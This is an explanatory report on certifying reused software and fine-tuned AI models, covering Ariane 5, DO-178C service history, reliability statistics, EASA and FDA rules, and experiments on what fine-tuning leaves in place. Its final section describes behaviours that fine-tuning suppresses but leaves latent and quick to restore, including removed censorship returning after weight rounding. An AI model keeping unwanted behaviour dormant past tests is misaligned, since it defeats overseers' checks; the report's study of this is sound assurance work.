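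An expert's reference can also be wrong. In 2012 an AdaCore programmer wrote a different division routine for the compiler, following an algorithm in a standard textbook by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. For one set of inputs, the routine returned 2,147,483,648 instead of 4,294,967,295. Knuth had corrected the error in 1995, but his correction also contained a mistake, which he fixed in 2005.

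AdaCore has since turned to formal proof, in which software checks mathematically that code meets its specification for every permitted input. By February 2022 it had proved 40 of the library's roughly 180 units and fixed a few more bugs, including one that could make a program write past the end of a block of memory. But people still have to write the specification, and if they copied it from faulty code, the proof would succeed despite the fault.

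### Why it worked for this library

The Ada library was a nearly ideal candidate, mainly because its intended behaviour was already documented. An engineer could compare a function with a published language manual written independently of the code. For the 1988 fuel display, the only comparable source might be a retired programmer's memory.

Experts matter even when good documents exist. Verocel also reverse engineered the logic for two programmable chips on a military aircraft after the customer's requirements turned out to be inadequate. Partway through, the customer's expert left, and the replacement knew the system less well. By then Verocel's engineers understood the design well enough to suggest changes themselves. They worried that two signals might arrive almost together and asked for a safety margin between them. The customer was reluctant because everything worked in the laboratory,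 and Verocel had to refuse to support the certification audits until the customer dealt with the problem.

The code also has to be readable. If a loop counts from 1 to 10 through a buffer whose slots are numbered 0 to 9, an engineer reading the code can tell that something is wrong without running it. A language model has no such code to read, so people inspecting its internals have to use other methods.

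Records are easier to rebuild for small units because engineers have less to guess about each one. A square root function has one purpose, and an engineer can describe it without knowing much about the aircraft. In a large system, a line of code is much further removed from any function a pilot would recognise. Engineers have to connect the two either in a few big steps, each of which is easy to get wrong, or in many small ones, which create more chances for error.

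Finally, engineers have to work from a fixed version of the code while they write its requirements. If the code turns out to need many changes, Romanski and colleagues advise stopping the reverse engineering to debug the program informally first, because each change can invalidate requirements just written.

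## Past performance as evidence, from Ariane 5 to the FAA's service history study

An applicant who has no proper records for a piece of software may still be able to show that it has worked well for years. DO-178C calls this service history and lets applicants offer it as evidence for certification. The conditions are strict because software that works well in one setting may fail in another. Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight because of guidance software that had worked well on its predecessor.

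### The loss of Ariane 5

Ariane 5 took off on 4 June 1996 with two inertial reference systems, which track a rocket's attitude and movement. One was active and the other was on standby, and both had the same hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

The fault was in the alignment function, which calibrates a unit while the rocket stands on the launch pad. Its results mean nothing once the rocket moves, but a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets kept it running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On those rockets, if controllers halted a countdown in its last few seconds, the function let them restart without a full alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need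 the feature. The board presumed that the developers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The rocket failed in five steps:

1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment function calculated a value that depends on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the value was much higher than the developers had expected.
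2. The program tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The standby unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same within a fraction of a second.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
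5. The rocket veered more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The airflow tore the boosters loose, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

The developers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might cause one. They protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, reasoning that these variables either had physical limits or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. The source code did not refer to any justification for the decision, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble finding the assumption.

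A ground test with simulated accelerometer signals for the planned flight would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. In the main flight simulations, the engineers used software models instead of the real units, which they had planned to include until they changed their minds in 1992. The board accepted their technical reasons but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

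The standby unit did not help because its designers had planned for random hardware failures, which rarely affect two units at once, but a design fault is present in every copy. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that no software function run in flight unless needed, and that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

Ariane 4's good record was evidence only about Ariane 4's usage domain. The software had always contained the unprotected conversion, which was harmless on Ariane 4's trajectory but fatal on Ariane 5's, so a hundred more successful Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed it. Lewis and Speece (2010), in *Reuse of Hardware and Software Products*, write that engineers often trace space mission failures to wrong assumptions about whether older designs suit a new use. A company that fine-tunes a model also has to compare usage domains if it wants to rely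 on the base model's record.

### What DO-178C asks of a service history

Section 12.3.4 of DO-178C treats service history as an alternative method. The applicant must get the certifier's agreement to use it and state which objectives the history will help to meet. DO-178B had offered a similar option, but *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a study for the FAA, reported that applicants had made little use of it. It said that applicants found it hard to show that a history was relevant and long enough, and that they had no consistent guidance on how to do so.

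Suppose the off-the-shelf library that calculates the fuel on board an aircraft has been used in road tankers for ten years. To get credit for those years, the applicant has to satisfy the certifier on four points.

To show that the history is relevant, the applicant has to show that the tankers used the same functions and modes as the aircraft will, with the relevant combinations of inputs. A tanker tilts by a few degrees on a hill, but an airliner may bank by 30, so if the library has a separate correction for steep angles, the tankers may never have run it. The applicant can claim no credit for that part. Any code that was deactivated in the tankers must stay deactivated in the aircraft. If the aircraft uses a different processor, some of the history may not count.

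DO-178C requires sufficient service history but doesn't set a number of hours. The amount needed depends on the software level, the differences between the old and new environments, the objectives in question and the applicant's other evidence.

Problem reporting must have been reliable. A driver who sees an odd reading may tap the gauge and drive on, leaving the maker with a clean record only because nobody reported the fault. The applicant has to explain any rise in the number of reports over time, separate software errors from other causes such as a broken probe, and confirm that the maker has corrected every safety-related problem. If the reports suggest a poor development process, for example because old errors keep recurring, the whole history may become unusable.

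The maker must also have kept the software under configuration control throughout. After each change, the hours logged before it may no longer count. If the maker issued an update every month for ten years, the tankers ran about 120 versions of the library, and the applicant may have only a few weeks of service history for the version it wants to install.

### Why most histories fail

The FAA paid the avionics company Thales to study how applicants could use this option. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) proposed two approaches, neither of which is FAA policy.

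The bottom-up approach turns the existing rules into a series of questions. An applicant first considers the component's software level, novelty and complexity, and how its failures would affect users. The applicant then compares the old and new environments, including the physical connections, the settings, and the volume, frequency and range of the data that the component receives. Ariane 5's guidance units would have failed the comparison of data range. Finally, the applicant fits a statistical model to the recorded failures to estimate how reliable the component is.

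Mutuel and colleagues found that most paths through these questions end with the applicant discarding the service history. Airlines often report failures in monthly batches with little detail, and there is no agreed way to classify faults or decide whether a statistical model fits well enough. In the researchers' own industrial practice, only electronic hardware at the lowest safety-related level, D, had earned credit for service history. They knew of no current use of software history in certification projects, so they had no real software data to analyse.

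An applicant needs the requirements and design of previously developed software to judge how complex it is and whether its past use exercised all its modes. But applicants usually turn to service history because those records are missing. Mutuel and colleagues recommend planning for service history during development, for instance by building in functions that record the conditions of each failure, but this doesn't help with software already in use.

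The top-down approach requires less detail. The applicant treats the component as a black box and describes its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. Higher levels need a fuller description, and Levels A to C also need a second description from an independent person. The applicant then has to show a minimum period of use: more than a million flight hours for Level A, 10,000 for Level B, 100 for Level C and one for Level D. The certification rules would have to change before anyone could use this approach.

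For Level A, the component must also perform only its intended function. It's hard to see how a service record could establish this. The 1988 fuel display could fly for a million hours without anyone setting the selector to 7, and the record would not show the bench-test function, so an applicant would have to look inside the component to find it.

### How many hours are enough

A short calculation can check the proposed minimum periods. Butler and Finelli explain that although a program gives either a right or a wrong answer to a given input, it has a failure rate because the inputs arrive at random. If each input has a small chance *p* of triggering a fault, and the program receives *K* inputs an hour, it will fail at an average rate of *r* = *Kp* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)^(*KT*), which is almost exactly exp(−*rT*).

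Suppose an applicant wants 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *r*. A program with a higher rate must then have less than a 1 percent chance of running for time *T* without a failure. Setting exp(−*rT*) = 0.01 gives *T* = ln(100)/*r*, or about 4.6/*r*.

To show a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), the applicant needs about 460,000 failure-free hours, which a fleet of 140 airliners would fly in a year. To show a rate of one in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), the applicant needs about 4.6 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of a thousand airliners flies about 100 million hours over a 30-year working life, so reaching that total would take 46 such fleets.

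The table compares these requirements with the periods the Thales researchers proposed. The target rates are the upper limits in EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes.

| Software level | Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Minimum hours proposed by Mutuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 1 million |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 10,000 |
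| C | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 100 |
| D | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 1 |

The proposed periods are shorter by a factor of 4,600 at every level, mostly because they allow for the component's share in causing an accident. Mutuel and colleagues divide this share by the target rate to get the minimum period, and a share of one in a thousand gives all four of their figures. That share may be fair for a component with several safeguards around it, but it would be far too low for the Level A fuel display, which has no separate warning behind it. The researchers say that the share is hard to work out and that few applicants are likely to manage it.

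The rest of the gap comes from a weaker standard of proof. They would accept at most one failure in the minimum period. A program that fails exactly at the permitted rate would pass this test 74 percent of the time, and one that fails twice as often would pass 41 percent. They also assume, for lack of better statistics, that design faults cause failures as often as random hardware faults do.

Ferrell and Ferrell describe a committee that tried to set minimum service periods for ground-based aviation systems but could not agree, partly because some people considered the study of software reliability too immature. European guidelines for air navigation software require a year of use without failure at the second-highest level and six months at the third, and do not allow the method at the highest. By the formula above, a year without failure gives 99 percent confidence only that the software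 fails less often than once in about 1,900 hours.

The formula also understates how much operating history is needed in practice, because it assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones and that users notice every failure. A single failure raises the requirement from 4.6/*r* to about 6.6/*r*, even if the applicant doesn't change the program. If the applicant fixes the fault, the program is different, and the earlier hours count only if the fix introduced no new faults.

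### Can anyone demonstrate one in a billion?

Butler and Finelli, who put the length of a direct test at more than a million years, also considered two ways round the problem.

One way to shorten testing is to run it faster than real time. This can work for a system that acts rarely. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they could demonstrate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in about 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Slower systems also tend to do more work on each input, so each test takes longer.

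The other is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish this independence by experiment for such rare failures, and that the theoretical arguments for it are too weak to take its place. Different programmers may misread the same requirement or stumble over the same difficult case. (Ariane 5 did not have even this protection, since its two units ran identical code.)

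Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a broader argument. They argue that engineers cannot show that they have met the one-in-a-billion target, though they do not consider the target excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure from a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

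More debugging brings smaller and smaller gains because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Those that remain are rarer and harder to find, and removing each of them helps less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

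A programmer who corrects a minor fault may also introduce a serious one, and there is no limit to how much worse the program could become. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a program's behaviour can give confidence in a repair only if the program runs for a long time without failure. They also point out that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to measure how much more demanding one environment is than another. Without such a measure, an applicant cannot convert a million hours in road tankers into an equivalent number in aircraft.

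A program with no dangerous faults would be perfectly safe even though no feasible amount of testing could prove it, so these arguments do not imply that critical software is unsafe.

### Adding what is known about development

Littlewood and Strigini considered whether engineers could reach the target by combining test results, operating experience and evidence of good engineering practice. They thought this would support stronger claims, but not claims strong enough to meet the target. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* again concluded that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

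Later researchers have tried to work out how much a combination can justify. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in all. He therefore doubts that standards will require quantification, and warns that people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

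Any combination of evidence has to account for doubt about that evidence. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a reactor's emergency shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. If the expert is wrong, the system could, at worst, fail every time. The worst-case chance of failure on a given demand is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01, or about one in a hundred, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1 percent doubt.

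Operating experience can reduce that doubt, because a system that always fails would be found out the first time anyone needed it. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis that Littlewood and Bloomfield supervised, develops this kind of conservative reasoning for programs that may have no faults. A simplified version of the calculation shows how evidence from development and use can be combined.

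Let *q* be an assessor's initial probability, based on how the developers worked, that a program has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, let *r* be the unknown rate at which it fails. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next hour is at most

((1 − *q*)/*q*) × *r* × exp(−*rT*).

An assessor who doesn't know *r* can assume the worst case. A program with a high failure rate would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very low rate is unlikely to fail in the next hour. The expression is largest in between, at *r* = 1/*T*, where it equals about 0.37 × (1 − *q*)/(*qT*).

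If a good development record makes an assessor 90 percent sure that the program has no dangerous faults, 41 million failure-free hours are enough to bring the estimated chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion. An assessor with no evidence from development, who treats all failure rates as equally likely, would need about a billion hours, or about 24 times as many.

A thousand aircraft would still need twelve years of flying to accumulate forty-one million hours, and they could start only once the program was in service. The history could come from a less critical use, but the applicant would then have to show that the two usage domains match.

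The result also depends heavily on *q*. An assessor might reasonably arrive at 90 percent for a small program after studying its requirements, reviews and tests. For software whose records are lost, even 50 percent might be generous, and at that value the requirement rises to about 370 million hours. Each value of *q* applies to only one usage domain. An assessor who judged that the guidance software had no dangerous faults when used on Ariane 4 might well have been right, but the same software destroyed Ariane 5.

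## Aviation and medical rules for reusing a trained model

Regulators have begun to extend their rules to software that learns from data. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) gives detailed guidance on reusing someone else's model in aviation. It covers open-source models, off-the-shelf models and transfer learning, its term for fine-tuning a model trained for another task. (Levels 1 and 2 are systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and are unrelated to software levels.) The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to individual certification projects.

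### What EASA asks of a reused model

Since nobody can trace a model's weights to requirements, EASA asks for "learning assurance". The developer has to show that it chose suitable data, controlled the training, and tested the model across its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the model is supposed to work. The ODD resembles the usage domain that applicants have to define for a service history.

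EASA expects the tests to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. If an engineer divides each of ten parameters, such as altitude and visibility, into five bands, there are almost ten million combinations of all ten. Taking the parameters two at a time gives 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125, which is manageable. But nobody has a similar list of parameters for the text that people might type into a language model.

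Suppose a company wants to warn helicopter pilots about nearby aircraft. It buys a network that a supplier trained to find aircraft, drones and boats in pictures from harbour cameras. Under Objective RU-01, the company must assess the impact of reusing the model before building it in. The assessment has to consider six things:

- **Intended behaviour.** The harbour network may ignore distant aircraft, which a pilot would want to know about.
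- **Operating conditions.** Cameras on a quay look up at aircraft against the sky, while a helicopter's camera may look down at them against fields.
- **Performance.** Missing one aircraft in fifty might be acceptable in a harbour but not in the air.
- **Documentation.** The supplier's records have to be adequate for the required level of assurance.
- **Legal limits.** The licence might forbid the new use.
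- **Development level.** The new use may demand more rigour than the supplier applied.

Objective RU-02 requires a functional analysis to confirm that an off-the-shelf model suits the requirements and architecture of the new system. Under Objective RU-03, the company must also analyse any functions the helicopter won't use, such as detecting boats, and prepare to deactivate them.

The company can use the supplier's documentation to meet several objectives on how the model was trained. One of them, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, calls for measurable limits on how the model will perform on new data. Where the documentation falls short, the company must meet the objectives itself, just as missing records do not lower the standard under DO-178C.

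If the company fine-tunes the network on pictures taken from helicopters, RU-02 and RU-03 apply to the base model. All fifteen of EASA's objectives on managing and verifying the learning process also apply. These objectives seem to cover the company's own training run, since EASA also asks the company to prepare new data sets for that run. If so, the base model's original training would be examined mainly through the impact assessment and controls on the model's documentation, version and quality. EASA does not explain how far back the company has to go.

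Its description of transfer learning also fits vision models better than language models. The early layers of a vision network detect edges and colours, so developers can often freeze them and train only the last layers for the new task. Engineers can then say fairly precisely which part they inherited unchanged. Fine-tuning a language model, by contrast, may change every layer.

For models that a regulator has already approved, EASA follows much the same scheme as DO-178C and considers what has changed:

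| Change | EASA's example or a similar case | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The same function at a different airport | Much of the data preparation, training and testing |
| Application | An aircraft detector that must now find drones | Nearly everything |
| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | Training and testing, but not data collection |
| Computer that runs the model | A new processor | Implementation and tests on the new hardware |

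If the model needs a higher development level, EASA allows reverse engineering to supply missing records. This is hard to apply to a neural network, because an engineer cannot use the model's weights to recover a complete list of training examples or find out who checked those examples.

### Where aviation's rules stand

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation through NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications that responds to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes it as the first of two proposals, with the second planned for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) listed the first proposal in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities but did not mention a second.

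EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, are writing a joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. They hope it will do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after the first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026.

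| Document | Status in late 2026 | Kinds of learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Mainly supervised learning, completed before use |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Consultation ended in February 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic |
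| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Supervised learning, completed before use |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy from 2024; approvals case by case | Models that do not change in service come first |

None of this gives the maker of a language model a clear route to approval. EASA's Issue 02 classes language models as hybrid AI, a category it leaves for later. The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Pretraining mostly uses unlabelled text, and assistant training often adds reinforcement learning, for which EUROCAE plans a separate report in 2027. The Issue 03 draft adds reinforcement learning, as EASA (2026) announced in June, but in September the agency still listed large language models among the emerging technologies it wanted to discuss with industry.

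A component's software level can also rule out a trained model. ED-324 will not apply above Level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no machine learning in components at Levels A or B. EASA also won't lower a network's level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. The fuel display from earlier sections could not use a trained model in either jet, since the safety assessments assigned the display Level B in one and Level A in the other.

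The FAA has started by considering neural networks in individual projects. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network is assigned design assurance Level D because it only advises the pilot. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations and recorded it in an issue paper, the FAA's usual document for handling novel features.

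This approach depends on the model staying fixed. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once approved, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. According to the extract in Urban Air Mobility News, a developer can train a learned model further on data from its flights but must put each new version through safety assurance. Even a slightly fine-tuned model would presumably count as a new version.

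The FAA also worries that ED-324 emphasizes how developers train a model too much and the finished product too little. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the model's expected error, its confidence, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A fine-tuner could measure many of these without the base model's records. But the FAA also wants the modelling data to cover all valid inputs, and this coverage is harder to show when someone else chose most of the data.

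The agency's definition of unintended behaviour could miss some problems in inherited models. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the term means whatever a model does with inputs from outside its ODD. But a base model may have learned something unwanted that appears in ordinary use. For example, a maintenance assistant might give worse advice about one manufacturer's engines because of what it read in pretraining. That behaviour is unintended in the everyday sense, but the definition would not cover it because questions about those engines are within the ODD.

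### Software of unknown provenance in medicine

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for inherited components. These include generally available software that was not developed for medical devices and older software without adequate development records.

IEC 62304 requires a manufacturer to identify the exact version of each component that is software of unknown provenance (SOUP). If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must also state what the component has to do and how well, specify the hardware and software it needs, and check the supplier's published list of faults for any that could create a hazard. The manufacturer does not have to reconstruct the supplier's development records, so the standard is more lenient than DO-178C. It relies heavily on the manufacturer's control of risks in the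 device as a whole.

In *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021) proposed applying the concept of SOUP (software of unknown provenance) to trained models from third parties. For a model that marks possible fractures on X-rays, the supplier could document its intended use, training data, accuracy and known weaknesses. The device manufacturer could then test it on images from the kinds of patients and scanners the device will be used with.

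This comparison is weakest for known faults. The fault list for an ordinary library might include a function that fails on files larger than two gigabytes, and an engineer can make sure the device never creates such a file. A supplier might warn that its model is less accurate for children, but it could not list the children whose fractures the model will miss.

In its guidance on off-the-shelf software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also leaves responsibility with the manufacturer, who must ensure that the device is safe despite giving up control over the software's life cycle. For the riskiest uses, the FDA expects evidence of how the supplier developed the software, including an audit. A company that downloads a language model from the internet is unlikely to be able to audit its developer. If an audit is impossible and the risk remains high after other precautions, the FDA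 warns that the software may be unsuitable.

The FDA deals with inherited models more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It asks manufacturers whether they used a pretrained model and, if so, where they got it and what data its developers used for pretraining. Many fine-tuners could easily say where they got the model but could describe the pretraining data only in vague terms. When it published the draft, the FDA asked for comments on whether its recommendations were adequate for newer technology such as generative AI.

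### Switching off a function in a shared network

EASA's demand that companies deactivate unused functions has no obvious equivalent in the SOUP rules. It is also the hardest demand to apply to a neural network, and the concept paper does not explain how a company could meet it.

Removing boat detection from the harbour network looks easy. The network's last step produces a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a picture of a boat scores 4 for "boat", 1 for "aircraft" and 0 for "drone". Each label's probability is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of those powers for all three labels. The rounded results are 94 percent for "boat", 5 percent for "aircraft" and 2 percent for "drone".

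If the company deletes the boat label, the remaining probabilities still have to add up to 100 percent. The same picture then scores 73 percent for "aircraft" and 27 percent for "drone", and the helicopter's pilot may get a false warning whenever a boat comes into view. Deleting the unneeded label has damaged the function the company bought the network for. It would do better to keep the label and add a few lines of ordinary code to discard boat detections.

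A language model doesn't even have a separate label to delete, because it uses the same vocabulary to summarise a maintenance log, write a poem or give bad medical advice. Engineers also cannot show that a function is off by showing that its part of the network never runs, because every input uses nearly the whole network.

A tiny example shows why removing a function from shared weights can be difficult. Suppose a layer receives two numbers and multiplies them by a matrix *W*. Three functions use the layer, with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Because the layer is linear,

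*W*(1, 1) = *W*(1, 0) + *W*(0, 1).

The layer's response for the third function is therefore the sum of its responses for the other two, so an engineer cannot change the third response without changing at least one of the others. With a third input number, the engineer could give each function its own direction and remove one without affecting the rest. When functions outnumber the independent directions available to them, engineers cannot assume that they can remove one without changing the others, although clean removal may still be possible in real networks, which have many layers with nonlinear steps between them.

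Regulators still have good reasons to demand that unused functions be deactivated. An unused function brings risk without any benefit, as the alignment function did on Ariane 5. The demand also forces a company to find out what else its model can do. A company that cannot produce a convincing list of unused functions may choose a smaller model trained for one job. If regulators waived the rule whenever deactivation was difficult, they would favour the most general models, whose unused functions are the hardest to list.

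The opposing case is that a company can demonstrate deactivation only by restricting the model's inputs and checking its outputs with conventional software, which certifiers already know how to assess. Further training might make an unwanted function disappear from every test, but the company could not be sure that no other input would bring it back. EASA's paper partly provides for such input and output controls. Its objectives EXP-05 and EXP-06 call for systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD) and outputs stay within specified performance limits.

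Suppose a model reads a mechanic's note and chooses one of twelve repair codes. Ordinary code can reject anything that is not on the list, so the mechanic will never receive any other text, whatever the model's weights contain. Each answer carries at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information. A free-text answer of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 8,300 bits, and no simple rule can separate the acceptable answers from the rest.

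Limiting the model to the list of twelve codes prevents other kinds of output, but an inherited bias against one manufacturer's parts could still lead it to choose the wrong code. The company has to test for this, for instance by changing only the manufacturer's name in a note and checking whether the code changes.

RU-03 is better read as applying to the model together with the software around it. DO-178C allows deactivated code to stay in memory, so it would be odd to require a function to be removed from the weights. The company has to show that the function cannot affect the aircraft. It can show this for a function that needs an output the surrounding software blocks, but not for a disposition that affects the answers the software permits. If the model answers pilots in free text, the software can block very little, so the company has to rely much more on how fine-tuning changes the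 base model's behaviour.

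## Experiments on what fine-tuning leaves in place

After fine-tuning a model to remove an unwanted behaviour, a developer can show that the model no longer produces it in tests. But training may have erased the part of the network that produced the behaviour, or it may only have changed when the network uses that part. In the second case, the model resembles software with deactivated code, except that nobody has designed or verified the mechanism that keeps that part of the network inactive.

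Researchers can directly study what fine-tuning leaves in place by recording the numbers that pass between a model's layers and replacing some of them while the model runs. Several groups published such experiments in October and November 2026, on a question that dates back to 2023.

### The "superficial alignment" hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43 percent of cases.

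However, the judges may have been rewarding style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-weight model on the same 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7 percent of new problems and the second solved 46.5 percent, yet a language model acting as judge preferred the first copy's answers in 84 percent of cases. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more. The researchers called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

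Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to already have an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score on a task. The program may contain training examples, a correction to the weights or a well-chosen prompt, all of which count towards its length. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information must already be in the model.

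Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs of only 151 kilobytes that gave strong results on some tasks. The smallest model they used has three billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up about 6 gigabytes, some 40,000 times as much. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After assistant training, far shorter programs reached the same level. The researchers set no program length above which the change stops being superficial, so on their account the hypothesis is a matter of degree.

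*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on examples and reinforcement learning can each either bring out behaviour that the base model could already produce or create new behaviour. A certifier therefore can't assume from the training method that fine-tuning has changed only the model's style.

### Two rates of forgetting

Nobody has a full list of the rules a commercial model has learned, so it is hard to tell whether training has removed one. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial language whose rules the researchers knew completely.

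In the main version, the language has 24 symbols. A sequence starts as a single symbol, which a rule replaces with a pair. Further rules replace each symbol in the pair with another pair, and after four rounds the sequence is 16 symbols long. At each level, every symbol has six possible rules, which are synonyms because all six stand for the same symbol. This gives about 11 trillion possible sequences.

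Luo and colleagues trained small networks of 12.6 million weights to predict these sequences. They then deleted three of the six rules for each symbol at every level and continued training on what remained of the language, about 344 million sequences. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the data, but the training did not explicitly penalise them.

During fine-tuning, the researchers measured how often the network's output used a deleted rule. They also tested how the network processed deleted rules in its input by replacing one of the remaining rules in a sequence with a deleted synonym and comparing the network's internal states on the two versions. If the states matched, the network was still treating the two rules as equivalent.

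The share of deleted rules in the output quickly fell from a half to almost zero, first at the lowest level of the grammar and last at the highest. But the internal states kept matching until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps. In between, the network hardly ever wrote a deleted rule but could still use one in its input to predict what came next.

How the weights move explains this. At each step, the training program changes each weight by roughly the same small amount, *η*, which depends on a setting called the learning rate. If the data keep pushing a weight in one direction, it moves about *ηt* in *t* steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the weight typically moves only *η*√*t*. A distance that takes 100 steps under a steady push therefore takes about 10,000 under random ones.

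Luo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning steadily suppresses the deleted rules because none of the new data contains them. They think the internal representations fade through random drift, because the new data, on average, neither protects nor damages them. If so, cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take ten times as long and fading a hundred times as long. They tried three learning rates across a tenfold range, and the results fitted both predictions.

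In another test, the researchers stopped pushing a symbol's score down once it was far enough below the best score. Suppression levelled off, but the representations faded on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not causing the fading. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values during training preserved the representations, and the deleted rules still stayed out of the output. Suppression evidently needs only a small change in the weights, which may help explain how rounding a model's weights can bring back censorship that a fine-tuner had removed.

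The researchers also retrained one network on the full language from different points in its fine-tuning. If they started after suppression but before the representations had faded, the network relearned the rules above the lowest level much faster than a new network learned them. If they started late enough, it had lost most of this advantage. Showing a fine-tuned network half a sequence that contained deleted rules did not make it use them in the other half. So a dormant behaviour may be hard to trigger with a prompt even when it is quick to retrain.

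To see whether human language behaves the same way, Luo and colleagues trained a network of about 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. When they then fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. To test whether it still represented French, they compared its internal states on normal French sentences with those on the same sentences with the words shuffled. The difference between the two began to shrink only after about a hundred steps.

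Until then, it could recover its French almost immediately when the researchers reintroduced the language. After a thousand steps, it needed nearly as much retraining as a network that had only ever seen English. English and Turkish gave similar results, but in two larger code-writing models, the researchers saw the two rates only "in limited cases".

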